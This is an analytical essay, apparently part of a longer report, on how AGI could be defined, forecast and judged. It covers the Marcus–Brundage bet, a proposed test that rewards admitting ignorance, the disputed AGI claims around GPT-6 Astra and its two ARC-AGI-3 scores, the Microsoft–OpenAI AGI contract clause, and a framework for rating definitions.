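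Evidence can settle a forecast when the question is precisely worded. In 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. Hardly anyone disputes what those problems are, so the experts were disagreeing about what AI would achieve. The proofs of September and November 2026 have gone a long way towards settling that disagreement, 14 years before the deadline. The Clay institute's two-year rule leaves a little room for argument about the word "solve", but far less than there would be about "general".

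### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, used this approach in December 2024. They agreed on ten tasks, rather than arguing about AGI, and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser will give money to charity.

The AI has to follow a new film and summarise it without making anything up, and answer questions about a new novel. It has to write short biographies without obvious hallucinations and legal briefs without invented cases. It must learn almost any new video game within hours, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and to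 make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Three of the tasks, those about films, biographies and legal briefs, explicitly forbid invented material. Brundage can still win the bet if AI fails two of the ten tasks, so none of these three is necessary on its own, but he loses if AI fails all three. This rule therefore gives honesty about facts more weight than a definition that assigns it 4% of a total score.

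Some of the tasks are much easier to judge than others. A proof checker can verify the mathematical one almost by itself, and the large Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that AI is close to doing it, though the bet asks for arbitrary proofs from the literature. Legal researchers can look up every case cited in a brief. But literary critics disagree about which human novels deserve a Pulitzer, so Marcus and Brundage could disagree about who won even if they agreed on what a machine had written.

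### Forecasts of the end of hallucination

AI executives have also forecast when hallucination would decline. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that language-model hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it would take a year and a half or two years to get the problem to a much better place, after which people would no longer talk about it.

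Suleyman was wrong by any ordinary reading of his prediction, since leading models of late 2025 still hallucinated often on AA-Omniscience and, even with web search, on HalluHard. Altman was arguably right that things would improve, but people kept talking about hallucinations. OpenAI researchers published *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, just after his two years ended.

Neither forecast included a way to measure the problem, so both can be defended even if they seem wrong. A defender of Suleyman could point to Gemini 4 Argon's very few wrong answers on the newer AA-Omniscience test and claim that his forecast was about a year early. A critic could reply that Claude Fable 5.1 made many more errors on the same test, or that the test doesn't include false premises and long documents. To settle this, Suleyman would have had to specify in 2023 the questions, the model, whether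 it could search, and an acceptable error rate.

### A forecasting question for the ignorance criterion

The same details are necessary to turn the ignorance criterion into a forecasting question. One version might ask whether any commercially available AI system will pass the following test before 1 January 2029:

1. After the system's release, an independent organisation writes 1,000 short questions, 100 in each of ten fields such as law, medicine and geology. In each field, 60 questions have an answer that was public at least a year before the release. The other 40 have none, because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or concern something that nobody knows on the day of the test.
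2. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0. For a question without an answer, pointing out the problem counts as declining, and anything else counts as a wrong answer. The instructions to the system state these rules.
3. In every field, the system answers at least 30 of the 60 answerable questions.
4. In every field, its score is at least 0.
5. The system has no internet access and gets one attempt at each question.
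6. Three judges with no ties to the developer mark the replies without knowing which system wrote them, and the majority decides. A reply that names an answer counts as an answer, however much it hedges.
7. The organisation tests the five most widely used systems every year. If none has passed by the deadline, the question resolves as "No".

Using new questions prevents developers from training on the answers, and the one-year rule excludes questions about events the model could not have heard of. The penalty of 3 sets the pass mark at 75% correct among the answers the system gives, including any it invents for unanswerable questions. The seventh clause is there because of *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecasting question that depends on someone volunteering to run a test may never be resolved.

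The table shows how four imaginary systems would do in a field.

| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of answerable questions attempted | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | Fails on coverage |
| Always answers | 50 | 50 | 100% | −100 | Fails on score |
| Narrow medical system, in medicine | 42 | 3 | 75% | 33 | Passes this field |
| Narrow medical system, elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | Fails on coverage |
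| Reference program | 36 | 2 | 63% | 30 | Passes every field |

The system that always abstains meets the fourth clause because it loses no points, and only the minimum coverage requirement rules it out. The system that always answers gets 10 of the 60 answerable questions wrong and invents answers to the 40 unanswerable ones. Even if it answered all 60 correctly, it would lose 120 points for the invented answers and score −60.

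The medical system is well calibrated and declines every question outside its field, so it admits ignorance as the criterion requires. It still doesn't qualify as AGI because it must also answer half of the questions in every field, a requirement that tests breadth of knowledge rather than self-knowledge. A 50% minimum for the whole test would be weaker, since a system that knew five fields perfectly and nothing about the other five would meet it.

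The reference program still passes, though almost nobody would call it an AGI. It is a larger version of the program that Kalai and colleagues imagined, with a whole encyclopaedia in place of a fixed list of answers. A developer might object that the fifth clause bans the internet but leaves unclear whether a built-in database is a tool. Banning databases would exclude this program, but an equally limited language model trained to do the same thing with its parameters would pass.

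The draft has a second loophole, which lets a system pass without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a system recognises all the unanswerable questions from their wording and answers the rest with 90% accuracy. It gets 54 right and 6 wrong, for a score of 36, and passes. The organisation could close the loophole by choosing harder questions, so that the system would get only half of the answerable ones right if it attempted them all. A system that picked 30 of the answerable questions at random would then get about 15 right and 15 wrong and score about −30, while one that could tell which answers it knew would still pass.

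Without that change, the answer to the forecasting question might soon be "Yes". On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and 4% incorrectly. At the same rates, it would attempt about 37 of the 60 answerable questions in a field and earn about 28 points, so it could invent answers to up to nine of the 40 unanswerable ones and still pass. Those rates are averages over many subjects, and it might do worse in one of the ten fields or invent more than nine answers. Still, someone who defined AGI by this test could reasonably expect it by 2028. An expert who defines AGI differently and expects it in 2050 could agree that a model will pass the test by 2028 without changing their own forecast.

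## Who decides that AGI has arrived, and whether the term should be kept

A forecasting question names the people who will settle it, but nobody is appointed to judge a company's suggestion that AGI has arrived. OpenAI made such a suggestion when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman admitted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "an irrelevant marketing term" at best.

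### The claims about Astra and the replies

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was less hesitant and declared within days that "AGI has arrived," according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and another 400,000 were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year, and that he based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents. His commercial interest is a reason to ask what would have made him withhold the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

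AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September, points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. Since no test is generally accepted, the Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Some had never been run on Astra, and for the Turing test the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The same caution applies to the proofs that followed in the autumn, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Together these proofs reveal a lot about the state of AI, but a single system has to meet a definition of AGI on its own.

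According to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, Gary Marcus replied that such a claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence. He pointed to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, which at least come with a pass mark.

Musser asked three researchers who worked on AGI before the term was fashionable, and they disagreed too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things, even if badly. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person while reading far less. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. A higher score for Astra probably wouldn't change the first two opinions, since Agüera y Arcas is concerned with how broad a system is and Bach with how much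 it needs to read.

The obvious standard for OpenAI is its own charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials did not formally claim AGI. The materials reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. These scores are too low to suggest that Astra outperforms people at most jobs. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* adds that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The article acknowledges that the omission proves nothing either way, and even GDPval covers single tasks rather than whole jobs. Astra is also a weak candidate under the ignorance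 criterion, given its 50% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark about Astra as a historical claim that people will one day look back on this period as the beginning of an era, as they do with the first smartphones. This charitable reading is probably right, in which case Brockman did not mean that Astra had passed any test. But if people can recognise AGI's arrival only in retrospect, nobody can act on it at the time.

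No public authority decides whether AGI has arrived either. The American review of new models is voluntary and does not amount to approval, and Europe has no check before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The Cybernews poll in October showed that researchers remained divided after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

### One model and two scores

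Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same private games. Only the harness, the software around the model, differed.

| Harness | What Astra could carry forward | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chose to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
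| Provider Adapter | Its own reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

A player who remembers why a move failed doesn't need to work it out again. In cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

If everyone had agreed before the launch to call any system that scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 an AGI, Astra would have qualified in one harness and not in the other. The same is true of any threshold above 62.7% and up to 99.9%, a range that includes most of the figures people would be likely to choose. A threshold therefore means little unless the definition also specifies the harness.

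The two scores also confused comparisons between models. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points more than Sol. The other 37 points, two-fifths of the apparent gain, came from changing the harness. Sol had benefited from similar changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness had understated what Sol could do. In one game, where no leading model had got beyond the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

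The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers because it treats them all alike. The adapter is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, since human testers didn't have to forget their train of thought between moves, and customers may use the model with its memory intact. But a developer who designs the features the harness relies on has some influence over the result. ARC Prize published both scores, which is better than choosing one.

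Even after the higher score, ARC Prize was not persuaded that Astra was an AGI. Its staff member Greg Kamradt praised Astra on OpenAI's launch page as the best model the organisation had ever tested, and Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Yet ARC Prize stated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. According to Business Standard, the reason is that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Bauschard reports that the next test in the series will assess invention, such as whether a system can come up with new concepts and research programmes.

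ARC Prize's definition of AGI has not changed, so it is unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts. The definition covers every skill a human can acquire, and a few hundred games can only sample those skills. Failing ARC-AGI-3 can therefore be strong evidence that a system is not AGI, but passing is only an indicator that it is. The tests would settle more disputes if ARC Prize specified in advance which result on which test would convince it that a system is AGI.

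### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the same question. OpenAI began its partnership with Microsoft in 2019 by licensing what it called "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) adds that OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

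The charter's sentence was too vague for this purpose. In December 2024 The Information, a technology publication, reported that under an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

The profit test is absurd as a definition of intelligence. A sufficiently popular narrow product could meet it, while a system that could do every human job would not if competitors drove its price down to cost. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because it addressed Microsoft's risk that OpenAI would declare AGI and leave before its investors had made their money. Accountants are also better placed to estimate profits than to judge general intelligence, although the words "could generate" would still have left room for dispute.

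Microsoft (2025) announced a different arrangement in October of that year. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Two things depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

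Microsoft's exclusive rights were also to last until AGI, but its rights to use OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and covered models made after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the definition they would apply. A panel avoids leaving the decision to an interested party, but it still needs a standard, and three experts from Musser's article would have reached three different conclusions. In February 2026 the companies jointly said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

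Two months later they abandoned the link. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a now non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Aguilera Briones was more cautious, because the published terms do not explain the companies' reasons or whether the panel still has a role. Brockman largely settled the point at the Astra briefing, 129 days after the announcement, by saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

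The companies thus tied their agreement first to a sentence in a charter, then to a sum of money, then to a panel's verdict, and finally to fixed dates. They never had to find out whether the panel could do its job. These changes suggest that AGI is a poor contract term, at least when the two sides want opposite verdicts. Because the dates were fixed, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without costing Microsoft anything.

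### Scoring the definitions, including the ignorance criterion

If no definition is neutral, people can at least compare how well each would work as a public standard. The framework that Aguilera Briones published in June 2026, called DAF-AGI, is designed for this. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Operationalisability:** whether the definition states a test whose result other people could reproduce.
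- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth across subjects fixed in advance, or success under conditions the system was not prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** whether it makes clear if the system has to act on its own. Either answer earns a high rating, and only silence earns a low one.
- **Reference standard:** whether it specifies precisely what the system must match or beat.
- **Stability:** whether the rule keeps its meaning over time, with dated versions of any changes.

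Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements. A separate, unrated audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Having an interest in the verdict does not count as proof that a definition is wrong.

Brockman's remarks would get a low rating on the first criterion, since no result would have shown him to be mistaken. The ignorance criterion does better, but how much better depends on its form. The last two rows of the table show ratings under the framework's rules for two versions of it, Noever and McKee's quiz and the 1,000-question test described as a forecasting question. Aguilera Briones assigned the other ratings.

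| Definition | Operationalisability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
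| "I don't know" quiz | Partial | Partial | Partial | Low | Partial |
| 1,000-question test | High | Partial | Partial | High | Partial |

Anyone can mark the quiz, but it has a low rating because it sets no pass mark for AGI, so a developer could choose one after seeing the results. Its 49 categories are broad, but a single overall score lets a model offset failure in one with success in another. The meaning of that score also changes as mathematicians solve the problems.

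The 1,000-question test has fixed pass marks in every field. It misses a high rating for generality only because the testing organisation chooses the ten fields. If the rules listed the fields, the test's ratings would equal the best in the table.

This is a problem for the framework, because a searchable encyclopaedia that declined any question whose answer it could not find would pass the test. Aguilera Briones accepts that a low rating does not mean that a definition misdescribes intelligence. The encyclopaedia shows that a high rating does not mean that a definition describes it well. Generality and the reference standard are supposed to prevent this by keeping a definition close to the ordinary idea of general intelligence, but in this case they do not. DAF-AGI can show whether observers would agree on a verdict, but someone still has to judge whether the verdict is about intelligence.

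The audit is perhaps more useful. Noever and McKee had Claude and GPT-4o write their questions, then tested models from the same two developers alongside others. This may not have biased the scores, but a public standard should disclose such an overlap. Which company benefits also depends on whether the definition emphasises knowledge or admitted ignorance. On the AA-Omniscience figures, a definition that required few invented answers would suit Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses, while one that required the most correct answers would suit Anthropic. If either company wrote the standard, an outside body would need to certify the results and approve any changes.

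### The case against a single definition

Some researchers doubt that any amount of careful drafting will help. *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper from January 2026, objects that claims of generality leave out the task distribution, meaning how often each kind of task comes up. Let $D_i$ be the share of tasks that are of kind $i$, and $s_i$ the system's success rate on them. Its overall success rate is

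$$G_D = \sum_i D_i\, s_i$$

Suppose one system succeeds at 95% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and another succeeds at 70% and 60%. If nine tasks in ten are routine, the first system scores 87.5% and the second 69%. If only three in ten are routine, the first scores 42.5% and the second 63%. With a threshold of 60%, the first system therefore counts as an AGI under the first mix of tasks but not under the second. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same difficulty, since the choice of reference machine determines the weight given to each environment.

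The weights matter only for systems that beat people at some kinds of task but not others, as all current systems do. A system that beat people at every kind of task would beat them whatever the weights. A definition could avoid weights by requiring a pass on each kind of task separately, as the 1,000-question test does for its fields, but someone would still have to choose which kinds to include.

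Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating AGI as the goal of their field. One reason to agree is that the word can make people with different aims believe they share one. Aguilera Briones describes a similar position, that disputes about AGI are really about which abilities are worth building. More evidence about machines would not end such disputes. Getting a system to admit ignorance, for example, is a goal that does not need the word. A developer can try to halve the number of invented answers, and a customer can check whether the developer succeeded, without either having an opinion about AGI.

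The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. The launch of Astra supports them to some extent, because if AGI did arrive on 3 September, nothing happened that day as a result. A model's effects depend on what it can do in particular jobs, how much it costs and how quickly people adopt it, all of which change gradually and at different rates. But a gradual process can still have important stages, and people might reasonably want a name for one of them.

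### The case for keeping the term

A vague word can be useful as long as little depends on its exact boundary. AGI worked well enough as a shared label for the researchers who first adopted it. Aguilera Briones distinguishes several uses of a definition, and notes that helping people to coordinate requires much less precision than issuing verdicts. Governments draw poverty lines in different places, and nobody suggests giving up the word "poverty", but anyone who reports a poverty rate has to state which line they used. Anyone making a claim about AGI could likewise name the definition, the test and the harness.

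Another argument for a shared definition is that if countries use the same threshold, their audits and safety rules can work together, and small states do not have to write their own standards. Aguilera Briones accepts this but worries about states that adopt a threshold they had no part in writing. Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate their AGI clause when it no longer suited them. A government that copied a company's definition into law would have no part in such negotiations, so it would need enough expertise of its own to contest the definition and refuse later changes.

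The hardest case is AGI as a trigger for policy. Supporters can point out that a government may have to act before anyone is sure. If an unnecessary precaution costs $c$ and failing to take a necessary one costs $h$, acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the trigger has been reached satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act once the probability of danger reaches 10%. By the same reasoning, a model that is unsure should decline to answer when a mistake would be serious. The government can admit it doesn't know whether the threshold for AGI has been crossed and still have a policy. But it has to know what that threshold is, because it cannot estimate the probability of an event that nobody has defined.

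For that reason, a specific ability makes a better trigger than AGI does. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI judged to have crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, which means it can find unknown software flaws and build working attacks against well-defended systems, largely by itself. OpenAI responded by restricting the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. It took no comparable step in response to the AGI era. OpenAI both wrote the cybersecurity threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it, which is a weakness, but outsiders can at least test whether a model can break into a computer.
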